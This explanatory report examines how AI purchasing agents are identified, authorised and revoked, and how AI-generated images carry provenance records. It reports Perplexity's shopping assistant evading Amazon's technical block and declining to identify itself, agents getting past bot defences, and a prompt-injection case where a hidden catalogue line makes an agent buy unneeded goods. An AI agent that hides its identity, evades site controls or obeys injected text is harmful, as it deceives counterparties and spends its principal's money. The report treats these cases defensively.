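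KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) covers delegation as well as identity. Vouched, an identity-checking company, donated it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, in March 2026. Its lowest level works with existing login tokens. The second level adds verifiable credentials for delegation and a way to revoke them, and the third adds permanent audit records. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) mentions early demonstrations in which agents bought goods for consumers, but no regular use.

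| System | What the counterparty can check | Who vouches for the agent | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The request comes from the same domain as before | Whoever controls the domain | IETF draft, used by several cloud agents |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa has approved the agent | Visa | Published in 2025; Visa counted hundreds of agent purchases that year |
| Agent Name Service | The domain, certificate and log entry agree | A registration authority | Draft with working software |
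| Agent cards | What the owner says about the agent | The owner | More than 150 supporting organisations in July 2025 |
| KYA-OS | Who the agent is and who gave it authority | The issuers of its credentials | In development, with early demonstrations |

Web Bot Auth is the most practical of these for the supplier today, because it requires no membership and works with an ordinary web shop.

### Agents that declare nothing

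An employee at the machine maker could avoid showing a credential by opening the supplier's shop in her own browser, logging in and letting an agent click for her. The shop would receive her usual cookies and network address, but no signature. Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature does not show that a visitor is human, automated or evading anything.

Sites can try to detect such agents. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) set up test sites with common defences, such as picture puzzles, computing tasks and Cloudflare's free tools, and sent six AI agents to them. Some agents got past every defence, but the researchers could distinguish all six from people, and from one another, by combining details of their network connections, requests and browsers. Features meant to hide an agent often made it easier to detect.

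Wang and colleagues also studied behaviour by having seven agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a test site. The students moved the mouse gradually, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to each button. A program trained on typing, scrolling and mouse movements identified the visitors with an F1 score of 0.999 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1). The score fell as low as 0.63 on a type of task missing from the program's training, but adding browser details kept it above 0.93. Cloudflare's free controls fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself.

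These results come from agents that made little effort to move like people, and developers could change that. Even a good detector would also make many mistakes in a shop where agents are rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 visitors are agents, and that a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 2% of people. It flags

0.95 × 100 = 95 agents and 0.02 × 9,900 = 198 people,

so about two thirds of the visitors it flags are human. If the shop blocked them all, it would lose twice as many human customers as it stopped agents. And a correct detection would still not tell the supplier whether the machine maker had authorised the order.

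### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

A dispute over one such browser has reached the US courts. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a browser whose AI assistant can shop in the user's own Amazon account. According to the opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

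Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and restrict them to the public parts of its site (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026). Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block its assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and its complaint alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update to evade it (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*).

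In a letter of 31 October, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of having "persistently refused to operate transparently" (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main US law against hacking) and a similar Californian law.

Amazon argued that a hidden agent endangers customers' data and makes shopping on its site worse. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports that Amazon also has to filter out ad views by AI before it charges advertisers. According to Search Engine Journal, Perplexity replied that Comet has the same permissions as its users because it works for them and they have given it access to their accounts. On that view, a shop that admits a customer has no right to require her agent to identify itself separately.

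A district court sided with Amazon in March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon's accounts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, first paused that order and then cancelled it on 4 August. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that the law punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and that here the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* on Eric Goldman's blog.

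Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. On 10 September the court refused Amazon's latest request and left the August ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The case continues in the district court.

The judges did not decide whether an agent has to identify itself. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that they also left open whether Perplexity had acted without authorisation, and suggests that an agent's technical design may matter a good deal in later cases. Unlike Comet, the purchasing agent runs on the US operator's servers and contacts the supplier directly, so a court could more easily find that the operator itself accessed the shop. The ruling concerns only the two anti-hacking laws, so it does not prevent a supplier from making identification a condition of its contract with the machine maker.

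### Limiting the action instead of the visitor

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) offers advice that works whichever side wins. Loosemore, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, wrote the August briefing for public services and established businesses. If an agent presents evidence of who runs it and what its user allowed, the organisation should check the evidence and keep a record. The organisation should limit actions that could do serious harm whether or not the agent presents evidence. It could cap spending, ask the customer for fresh confirmation, issue a receipt and provide a way to undo the action.

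Loosemore would treat a logged-in session as evidence that the visitor controls the account, but not as proof that a person did the clicking. The supplier could apply this fairly easily, because only a few actions in its shop can cause a large loss. It could let any visitor read the catalogue, accept prepaid orders from any logged-in account, and ask for confirmation before it ships more than 5,000 euros of goods on credit or sends them to a new address. The confirmation request should go to a telephone number or email address already on file, since an agent that controls the browser could confirm its own order on the screen.

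The briefing's diagram of the checks includes the rule "No signature, no entry", which is not entirely consistent with the text, where many agents are expected to arrive without any evidence. The rule makes sense for a separate entrance built for agents, but an agent turned away there could still use the entrance for people.

Fresh confirmation also uses some of the time the agent was supposed to save, so the supplier should keep it for unusual orders. For routine orders, a verified mandate is better. Signed orders within the mandate could go through at once, which gives the machine maker a reason to let its agent declare itself.

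### Using identification to shut out rivals

Perplexity had an understandable commercial reason for refusing to label its assistant, because Amazon would have used the label to block it. Amazon has its own AI shopping tools and earns money from advertisements that another company's agent may ignore. Flanagan argues more generally that agents that compare prices and buy without seeing advertisements threaten some existing business models.

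A reliable signature makes it easier to exclude agents. A shop that relies on detection will miss some agents and annoy some people, but with Web Bot Auth it can block a competitor's agents by adding one address to a list. The shop could also admit the agents and show them higher prices, though this does not seem to be common yet. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) finds that content written for agents alone is rare, and that access depends on how intermediaries enforce sites' rules.

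Those intermediaries could have more influence than any single shop. According to a figure cited by Fayolle and colleagues, 22.7% of websites used Cloudflare in May 2026. Cloudflare also maintains a directory of known bots and employs one of the two people who wrote the Web Bot Auth draft. If it treated unsigned agents as suspicious by default, many small sites would probably follow without thinking about it.

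Small operators would then suffer first. An IETF draft on hosted key directories points out that many individuals and small organisations cannot practically run their own directory, and that without one, sites cannot tell their legitimate traffic from abuse. The draft would let a registry publish directories for many operators while each keeps control of its own private keys. This would remove a technical obstacle, but sites could still refuse to admit these operators.

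Sites have legitimate reasons to block some automated visitors, which can overload servers, test stolen passwords or buy up scarce tickets. The EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court, welcomed the August ruling because users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. That reasoning protects a customer's choice of software but gives shops no way to tell a careful agent from a reckless one.

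The concern about exclusion is strong for public pages and for purchases paid in advance, where the shop risks little and could limit every visitor's requests. It is much weaker for sales on credit, because a supplier waiting 30 days for payment has always been entitled to know its customer. Where a dominant shop uses identification to keep out rivals, competition law seems a better remedy than letting agents pose as people, which would also hide fraudulent agents.

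### What an identifier reveals

Identification can also expose the person behind the agent. If an agent uses the same identifier everywhere, a pharmacy, a recruiter and a landlord can compare their records and learn that they share a customer. The agent's instructions may reveal even more. In Flanagan's example, someone tells an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a set amount and lets them attend a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline that received the whole instruction would learn far more than it needs to sell a ticket.

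Web Bot Auth avoids part of this problem because the signature identifies the operator. If the US operator has 10,000 customers, a shop that sees only its signature cannot tell them apart. A hobbyist who runs her own agent under her own domain lacks this protection, because every site she visits sees an address that belongs only to her. Meunier and Major advise against keys that belong to a particular person and against long-lived identifiers that are the same everywhere. They also say the protocol is the wrong choice for an agent that does not want to identify itself.

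One option is to use a different identifier for each counterparty, like the pseudonyms a personhood credential produces. But if a faulty agent sends the same order to five suppliers, each sees a different identifier, and none can tell that the others have the same problem. Only the operator can connect the five complaints, so the method works badly if the operator ignores complaints or keeps poor records.

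Selective disclosure lets the agent show a supplier some parts of a credential and hide the rest. For each field in the mandate, the finance officer's software generates a random number called a salt and hashes the field together with its salt. The officer signs the list of hashes. The agent gives the supplier the signed list and only the fields and salts the supplier needs. The supplier hashes each field with its salt and checks that the result is on the list. If the fields were hashed without salts, the supplier could work out hidden fields by hashing guesses and comparing the results with the list. For example, if it suspected that the monthly budget was a multiple of 1,000 euros, up to 200,000, it would have to try at most 200 hashes.

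This reduces traceability only slightly, because the hidden fields remain fixed. If the parties go to court, the machine maker can reveal the budget and its salt, and the supplier can confirm that they match the hash it received on the day of the order. Privacy is limited, though, because two suppliers that receive the same signed list can see that they dealt with the same mandate, unless the officer issues a fresh copy for each.

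Selective disclosure also cannot prove that a 17,000-euro order is within a limit that the supplier may not see. A chain of hashes can. The officer's software picks a random secret, hashes it 20 times, once for each thousand euros of the limit, and signs the result. The agent gets the secret. For the 17,000-euro order, it hashes the secret 3 times and sends the supplier the value it obtains. The supplier hashes that value another 17 times and reaches the signed result, because

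3 + 17 = 20.

The supplier now knows that the limit is at least 17,000 euros. It cannot tell whether the agent began with 3 hashes or 30, so it does not learn the exact limit. To pass off an order for 21,000 euros as within the limit, the agent would need a number whose hash is the secret, and finding one is computationally infeasible.

Zero-knowledge proofs extend this idea to whole credentials. An agent could prove that some company with a valid vLEI had approved the order, without revealing which company or showing a signature that two suppliers could compare. Such a proof may leave a cheated supplier with nobody to pursue. Designers can include an encrypted copy of the company's name that a court or another third party can decrypt, but then everyone has to trust whoever holds the key. The software is also more complicated, so a small supplier would probably have to buy it from a specialist.

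To trade on credit, the machine maker has to give its name, so hiding its identity would achieve nothing. Selective disclosure and a hidden limit would protect its budget, which it does want to keep private. The hobbyist would benefit more from separate identifiers, especially on sites that only answer questions.

### What the supplier in Singapore should see

The supplier should receive more information as its risk increases.

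| Stage | The supplier should see | The supplier should not see |
|---|---|---|
| Price enquiry | A signature from the US operator's domain | The machine maker's name, its budget, or prices from other sellers |
| Order on credit | Both companies' verified names, the instance's number, an urgent contact, and proof that the mandate covers this order | The spending limits, the agent's full instructions, or the purchasing history of the employee who set it up |
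| New delivery address | Fresh confirmation from the machine maker through a contact already on file | The employee's password or access to her email |
| Complaint | The operator's records of this order | Records of the operator's other customers |

The machine maker loses some bargaining power if the supplier recognises it at the first stage. A supplier that has seen the instance's number on an earlier order could connect it to the machine maker, so the operator should leave the number out of price enquiries or use a different one for each supplier.

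At the second stage, the supplier can check the signature, the names and the mandate with public keys it downloaded in the morning. But if the finance officer cancelled the mandate at noon, an order that arrived at one o'clock would still pass those checks.

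## Checking and revoking credentials at machine speed

The supplier could catch a noon cancellation by checking the mandate's status before accepting each order. This may be too slow or too expensive for a service that handles thousands of requests a second. How often to check depends on the time and money each check takes and on how much an agent could spend before news of a cancellation arrives.

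### The check step by step

When an order comes in, the supplier's software can apply the acceptance rule for delegation chains as follows:

1. Resolve the keys. The software finds the public key of everyone who signed a grant, starting from the trust anchor, either in its own store or by a fresh lookup.
2. Verify the signatures and dates on the grants and the order.
3. Check whether anyone has revoked a grant or a key.
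4. Compare the order with the mandate, including the principal, the goods, the price and the delivery address.
5. Reject replays. The software looks for the order's nonce among those it has already accepted. If the nonce is new, the software adds it in the same atomic operation.
6. Record the decision, the reason for it, and the age of the information behind it.

If a check fails, the software refuses the order and records why. It should check the nonce only after verifying the signatures, because otherwise an attacker could block a genuine order by first sending a forged one with the same nonce. *OpenAgenet* (2026) recommends that the record include where the revocation status came from, when the software observed it and how fresh it was.

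### Replays and honest retries

Replays can happen without theft. Agent software often resends a request when it gets no answer, and signed orders can end up in logs that many people can read. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) at eBay looked for such problems in AP2 and found that its specification did not require checkers to accept a mandate only once, or to confirm that it had reached the intended merchant.

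The researchers' own verifier hashes the task, agent, merchant and permitted actions, and compares the result with a hash inside the signed mandate. It then records the mandate's nonce, a single-use value, so that it can reject replays. In simulations it stopped every replayed or redirected mandate. A checker that tested only signatures and expiry dates stopped none, which was inevitable because it had no test for either attack. The speed result is more informative, with verification taking about 3.8 milliseconds on average at 10,000 transactions a second.

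The verifier can forget a nonce once the mandate has expired. With a validity of five minutes, it would have to remember at most

10,000 × 300 = 3 million nonces.

Legitimate retries need different treatment from replay attacks. Suppose the supplier accepts an order but its confirmation gets lost, so the agent sends the same order again. If the supplier answers only "replay", the agent may conclude that the order failed and sign a new one, and the machine maker would then get 800 bearings instead of 400. To prevent this, the supplier should store its answer with the nonce and resend the original confirmation.

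The supplier could also send a fresh challenge for each order. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), the agent signs this challenge together with the action, a hash of the mandate and a counter that only goes up. The challenge adds one exchange of messages to each order.

### How news of a cancellation travels

Credentials that expire quickly rarely need to be revoked. The freight sub-agent's grant lasts five minutes, so the carrier gains almost nothing by checking whether someone has cancelled it. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) recommends that tokens for most agent operations expire within minutes, although members of the group that wrote it have seen agents use tokens that last four months. The finance officer's mandate runs for 30 days, so she needs a way to cancel it early.

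Revocation has been a problem for website certificates for years. Traditional lists of revoked certificates scaled poorly, while live queries told a third party which site someone was visiting, according to *OAuth Status List* (Looker, 2023). The Token Status List is a more compact format. In its simplest version, the issuer gives each credential a position in a string of bits, sets the bit to 1 if it revokes the credential, and signs the whole string. A list for a million credentials takes up 125 kilobytes before compression. The supplier downloads the whole list, so the issuer does not learn which customer the supplier is checking. In November, the specification, *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026), was in the queue for publication as a proposed internet standard.

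Cancelling the mandate should also cancel everything granted under it, as Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) recommends. The supplier enforces this by checking every link in the chain. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) warns that if the supplier makes a live query for each link, the delay grows with the depth of the chain.

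The supplier also needs a rule for when the status server is offline. If the supplier accepts orders anyway, an attacker with a cancelled mandate only has to take the server down to get an order through. The OpenID Foundation wants systems to refuse instead of silently falling back on stored keys. The supplier can still allow the offline checks Reece wants if it sets and enforces a maximum age for stored data. Once the data is too old, a person can decide whether to accept the order.

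### What the checks cost

Griffin and colleagues estimate the cost for everyday US purchases such as rides and groceries, which they put at about 28 million a day. Each purchase comes with four credentials, for the company, the officer's role, the agent's mandate and the transaction. With the keys and revocation data already stored, checking all four takes about a millisecond:

28,000,000 × 0.001 s = 28,000 s, or about 0.32 server-days.

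One server could do the whole day's work in under eight hours. The millisecond is plausible, since Prakash's tests of AIP gave similar times.

Without stored data, the software has to fetch each issuer's current keys and revocation records from other servers. A workshop held for the paper put this at several seconds per chain. At five seconds, the total is

28,000,000 × 5 s = 140,000,000 s, or about 1,620 server-days.

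If each lookup took ten seconds instead of five, the total would double, which explains the paper's "thousands of server-days". Griffin and colleagues expect real systems to need tens to low hundreds of server-days. At five seconds per lookup, fresh lookups for roughly 2% to 10% of purchases would take 33 to 162 server-days.

The high figure probably overstates the hardware needed, because most of the five seconds is presumably spent waiting for other servers. A computer can wait for thousands of answers at once, although this doesn't shorten the customer's wait.

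In the paper's micropayment scenario, a million research agents each make 10,000 small payments a day for data or computing. That makes 10 billion payments a day, about 357 times as many as in the shopping example. Checking them would take 116 server-days with stored data and about 579,000 with fresh lookups. Griffin and colleagues conclude that a check could cost as much as the payment itself, or more. This seems too pessimistic for most payments. If a server costs 10 dollars a day, a five-second fresh lookup costs about 0.06 cents, and a one-millisecond check of stored data costs almost nothing. A check would cost as much as the payment only if it needed a fresh lookup and the payment was a small fraction of a cent.

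### How many micropayments there are

The best evidence on real micropayments comes from x402, a protocol that Coinbase launched in May 2025. A server answers a request with a price, and the visitor's software pays in a stablecoin (a digital token tied to the dollar) and repeats the request. The payments appear on public blockchains such as Base, so anyone can tally them, but analysts disagree about which ones to count.

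Griffin and colleagues use Base's narrow count of agent payments and mention a much higher one from the protocol's dashboard and the analytics company Chainalysis. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* excludes identified test payments and wash trades, in which people pay themselves to inflate the totals. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts every payment on Base over 280 days. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) covers three blockchains.

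| Source | What it counts | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griffin and colleagues, narrow count | Base, 30 days to 29 May 2026 | 3.1 million | $1.2 million | 39 cents |
| Griffin and colleagues, broad count | A comparable period | 72 to 75 million | $24 million | About 33 cents |
| Visa | May 2025 to 21 April 2026, adjusted | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| Ling and colleagues | Base, 280 days | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
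| Hodge | Three blockchains since May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |

*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) gives Chainalysis's own total for Base as just over 138 million by October, which is hard to reconcile with the broad monthly count. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its totals work out at about 14 cents per payment. A few large payments may pull the averages up. According to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), Chainalysis found that 87% of payments were between 0.01 and 10 cents.

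Many of the payments are not purchases by agents. Ling and colleagues classify 21.2% as fictitious and 63.8% as transfers within linked groups of accounts. After removing suspicious flows, Hodge estimates that agents account for 0.6% to 7.5% of the remaining value.

The narrow count comes to about 103,000 payments a day, which one server could check in under two minutes with stored data. Fresh lookups would take six server-days. The broad count, at up to 2.5 million payments a day, would take 42 minutes with stored data or 145 server-days with fresh lookups. Even the broad count is only one four-thousandth of the volume in the micropayment scenario, so server time is not yet a good reason to accept old revocation data. The supplier in Singapore has no such reason, because it can easily wait five seconds before accepting a 15,000-euro order.

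### How much can go out after a cancellation

Stored data makes checks cheap but delays revocation. Let B be the budget that remains, r the number of orders per minute, x the value of each order and d the delay in minutes before suppliers learn of the cancellation. If a central counter enforces the budget, the loss is at most

min(B, r × x × d).

Suppose attackers hijack the purchasing agent and it places a 15,000-euro order every two minutes, each with a different supplier. The finance officer cancels the mandate, but the suppliers refresh their data only every ten minutes. In that time the agent can place orders worth

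0.5 × 15,000 × 10 = 75,000 euros.

If the counter enforces the monthly limit and the agent has spent nothing so far, the loss stops at 60,000.

The formula counts only from the cancellation, so it leaves out orders placed before anyone notices the hijacking. If nobody notices for an hour, the agent can place 30 orders worth 450,000 euros before the finance officer acts. A centrally enforced budget would still limit the loss to 60,000 euros, so it protects the machine maker more than faster revocation does.

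The counter can also speed up revocation. If every order needs a fresh reservation, the finance officer can cancel the mandate at the counter, which then refuses all further requests. Only reservations it has already issued remain usable, so they should expire within minutes.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) proposes limiting credentials by number of uses as well as by time. In a simulation, an agent made 100 calls per time step. After revocation, it made 6,000 more calls with a credential that lasted 60 steps, 500 when the issuer's cancellation took five steps to arrive, and 50 with a credential good for 50 calls. The last result follows from the design, but it holds however fast the agent is. A credential for two orders would limit the machine maker's loss to 30,000 euros, though the agent would have to return to the issuer after every second order.

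Blackburn and colleagues would choose between stored and live data based on the risk of the transaction. The supplier could answer price enquiries with day-old data, check live before it accepts an order on credit, and check again before it ships. The last check takes almost no effort and could catch a cancellation that arrived while the bearings were still in the warehouse. Griffin and colleagues also want designers to set an explicit limit on the age of revocation data, but they leave open who should set it and who bears a loss that occurs within that limit.

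### Valid credentials on a hijacked agent

Prompt injection leaves an agent's credentials valid. If a hidden line in a parts catalogue causes the agent to buy 400 unnecessary bearings for 19,500 euros, the order passes every check, and the mandate only limits the damage.

*APort Vault* (2026) tested a payment policy check against messages designed to misuse an agent. At one level of the test, 79.4% of 34,972 attempts led the agent to request a transfer, but only 25 led to a transfer that the rules did not permit. The paper warns against treating the permitted transfers as legitimate, because checking where the money went against a list of approved recipients does not show whether someone had manipulated the model.

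Ordinary mistakes can also pass credential checks. In an example from *RAILS* (2026), an agent with a 60-dollar limit buys a charger from an approved merchant. The credentials are valid and the payment goes through, but the charger is the wrong version.

The software behind an agent's credentials can also change. The Coalition for Secure AI describes an attacker who replaces an agent's approved model while the agent keeps its credentials. New standing instructions can change an agent's behaviour too, and the OpenID Foundation notes that existing identity frameworks cannot represent this change.

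### What attestation adds

Attestation can detect some of these changes. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. The hardware hashes the software it loads, then signs a report containing the hash and a public key whose private key never leaves the protected area. An attestation service checks the report and issues a short-lived credential for that key. If someone swaps the software, the hash changes and the new version cannot get a credential.

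The report can cover more than the program. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), it includes the model, the agent's code, the user's policy, the input, the result and a nonce. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) more simply compares the model, the tools and a hash of the standing instructions with approved values before each run. It does not recheck agents that the request reaches later, which would include the freight sub-agent.

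The supplier can check a hash only if someone it trusts has published the correct value for release 4.2. The US operator also rents its model from the developer, so a report from the operator's server would not cover the model, which runs on the developer's server. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) says such hardware evidence is usually missing for cloud models, and suggests rerunning the declared model on recorded inputs and comparing the outputs. It adds that an attested agent can still silently acquire new tools.

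Attestation does not detect the malicious catalogue, because the catalogue is input and does not change the software. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) therefore proposes attesting behaviour, by checking an agent's observed actions against constraints derived from its authorised job. This could catch a purchasing agent that starts editing bank details, but it would probably miss the order for 400 bearings, because buying bearings is the agent's job.

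Attestation gives the supplier useful evidence that the operator runs the software it claims to run. Griffin and colleagues consider it an open problem to show that an agent is using its authorised configuration at the moment it acts.

### Who should run the final policy check

The supplier can establish that the machine maker authorised a kind of purchase. Someone else has to decide whether this particular purchase should go ahead now, based on the remaining budget, current sanctions lists and whether the company needs the goods. Griffin and colleagues compare five possible operators for this policy check but do not choose one.

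| Operator | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's bank | Regulated, and already checks sanctions and payment mandates | Banks have been slow to build systems for agents |
| The payment network | Fast, because the check is part of the payment | Unclear regulation across borders, and much trust in one company |
| An identity network such as GLEIF | Neutral between banks and payment networks | Nobody runs this at scale yet |
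| A specialist company | Quick to set up, with one company to hold answerable | Repeats work that others already do |
| The buyer itself | Most control over its data and rules | Too demanding for many small companies |

Whoever runs the check pays for it. For a bank, the cost is small compared with the payments it already screens. A network that handles payments of a few cents has to keep its checks very cheap, so it has a reason to accept older revocation data.

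For orders, the machine maker should run the check itself or choose a specialist that is independent of the US operator. Only the machine maker's own stock and purchasing records can show that it already has enough bearings, so this check has the best chance of catching the hijacked order. The check must be ordinary software that the agent cannot alter. Terminal 3, a security company that contributed to the GLEIF paper, treats the model as untrusted and has a separate, protected program hold the keys, apply the rules and sign. Running such a check in-house became easier in May 2026, when Anthropic began to let companies run an agent's tools on their own systems while Anthropic hosts the agent.

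The bank does not normally see orders, but it should still check the payment, because a fraudster may have changed the account number since the order. The supplier does not need to know who runs the policy check as long as it receives a signed approval for the exact order. If the same service runs the policy check and the budget counter, the counter's reservation can serve as that approval.

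## Marking the content an agent produces

A signed approval covers an order on its way to the supplier. Agents also produce messages, drawings and images, which people copy, edit and pass on to others who never dealt with the agent. Suppose the machine maker needs a protective cover for its bearings and no catalogue has one that fits. The purchasing agent uses an AI image model to make a realistic picture of the cover and emails it to the supplier in Singapore. The supplier crops the picture for its catalogue, and a distributor in China posts it on an online marketplace, where a buyer could easily mistake it for a photograph of a finished product.

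Software can make a picture that an agent produces traceable by attaching a signed provenance record to the file, hiding a watermark in the picture, or storing a fingerprint of it for later comparison.

The main format for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The group calls these records Content Credentials. Leica released the first consumer camera to create them in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and image generators now attach them too.

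### Inside a C2PA record

C2PA (2026) sets out the procedure in its technical specification. For the picture of the cover, it would run roughly as follows:

1. The image software writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the file. For a new AI image, these include the time of creation, the name of the software, and a standard code for content from a trained AI model.
2. The software hashes the file. The record usually goes inside the file, so the hash leaves out the bytes reserved for it. C2PA calls this hash a hard binding, because it fits only this exact file.
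3. The software lists the assertions with a hash of each, including the assertion that contains the file's hash. C2PA calls this list the claim.
4. The software signs the claim with a private key and adds the certificate for the matching public key.
5. If possible, it gets a signed time stamp from an independent service. Without one, the record stops being valid when the certificate expires.
6. It puts the record into the file or stores it separately, for example on a server.

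If someone changes the cover's colour, the picture no longer matches its hash. If they replace the hash, the assertion containing it no longer matches the claim, and if they also update the claim to match, the signature fails. They could still discard the record and sign a new one with their own key, so the supplier needs to know whose key signed the record.

C2PA therefore grades a record as well-formed if it follows the format, valid if the signature and dates also pass, and trusted if the signer's certificate also leads to a trust anchor on the checker's list. C2PA maintains a list of trust anchors for signers. It also maintains one for time-stamping services, according to C2PA (2025). Its Conformance Program certifies the software that makes records, the software that checks them and the certificate authorities, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026).

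The supplier can also add its own trust anchors, or keep what the specification calls an "address book" of individual signers it trusts. After its telephone call to the machine maker, it could add the US operator's certificate to that address book.

### When someone edits the picture

If the supplier crops the picture with software that supports C2PA, the software adds a second record that refers to the original picture, lists the crop, and has its own hash and signature. The agent's record stays in the file as history, although its hash no longer matches the cropped picture.

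The new record can mark where an edit was made. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) gives examples such as a rectangle in a photograph, 14.5 seconds of a video, and paragraphs 3 to 5 of the first section of a PDF. If the supplier's designer retouches the cover by hand, the software can label that step as a human edit, so a later reader can see that a model made the picture and a person changed it.

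The supplier may also remove some older assertions, such as a location, but the new record must list them. The supplier may not remove the history of actions or the hash of the file.

All this depends on the editing software. Ordinary software may drop the record or leave the old one in place with a hash that no longer matches the file. The distributor's software will report a mismatched hash, but it can't distinguish a legitimate crop from a forgery. A screenshot is a new file and has no record.

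### What a valid record proves

A valid record proves that someone with a particular private key signed claims about a file, and that nobody has since changed the claims or the protected parts of the file. If the record is also trusted, an issuer the checker accepts has certified the key.

A valid signature does not prove that the claims in a provenance record are true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that a record can attribute an AI image to a human author and still pass every cryptographic check. The signer also does not vouch for everything in the record. C2PA attributes "created" assertions to the signer, but not "gathered" ones, which come from elsewhere, such as a caption that a user typed. The signature protects both kinds from later changes.

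A valid record also does not prove that anyone authorised the picture. Otsuka and colleagues note that provenance cannot show whether an agent's behaviour matches what its principal intended. The machine maker may never have seen the picture, and the cover it shows may not fit the bearings.

*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) concludes that a missing record leaves the content's origin unresolved. If the distributor's copy has no record, the picture could be a photograph, an AI image from a tool that makes no records, or an AI image that lost its record on the way.

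### Security flaws in the standard

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) make the most serious criticism of C2PA in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*. They analysed its core protocols with formal methods, tested products that use it, and concluded that the standard does not achieve its own security goals and that nobody should rely on it yet for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures or legal evidence.

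Revocation is the weakest point. C2PA makes checking for revoked certificates optional, partly because a live query can reveal what someone is looking at. It also forbids downloadable revocation lists, though the researchers consider them better for privacy. In one example, someone used a Nikon camera to sign an AI image, and Nikon then revoked the camera's certificate. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid and another tool reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation. If a thief stole the key of the purchasing agent's image software, the supplier might likewise go on accepting forged records after the certificate was revoked.

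The researchers also replaced time stamps without detection. The time stamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the time stamp, so an attacker can remove it and add another. They changed the location in a picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro without invalidating the signature, because the phone leaves the location out of the hash so that users can delete it later.

An image from a pilot programme in Arizona passed the checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later, although the file had not changed. A supplier that expects a dispute should therefore check a picture when it arrives and keep a dated copy of the result.

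These examples show what can go wrong but not how often. The underlying cryptography is well tested, and most of the problems concern dates, revocation and unprotected data. Those problems matter less for a sketch of a cover than for a photograph of rusty bearings in a claim for damages. Golaszewski and colleagues report that version 2.3 of the specification and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

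### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark can remain in a picture that has lost its signed record. The image software changes many pixels very slightly, in a pattern that people don't notice but a detector can find. Because the pattern runs through the whole picture, part of it can survive cropping or compression. It can hold much less information than a signed record, often only a short number or the fact that a certain company's model made the picture.

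A fingerprint requires no change to the picture. Software calculates it from what the picture looks like and stores it in a database. A simple method divides the picture into squares and writes 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for each that is darker. With four squares of brightness 200, 180, 60 and 40, the average is

(200 + 180 + 60 + 40) / 4 = 120,

and the fingerprint is 1100. After a messaging app compresses the picture, the values might be 190, 175, 70 and 45. The average is still 120 and the fingerprint is still 1100, although a cryptographic hash of the file would be completely different. Real fingerprints are much longer, and the search also accepts near matches. For this reason, two different grey covers on white backgrounds might be confused, and C2PA does not allow a fingerprint to replace the hard binding.

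The two methods work well with signed records. Before sending the picture, the operator stores a copy of its record in a searchable repository and hides the record's number in the picture as a watermark. If the picture later loses its record, software can read the number and fetch the copy. C2PA calls this a durable credential. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* recommends this over repeating the same claim in the record and the watermark. The recovered record will not match the cropped file's hash, so someone still has to compare the picture with the original.

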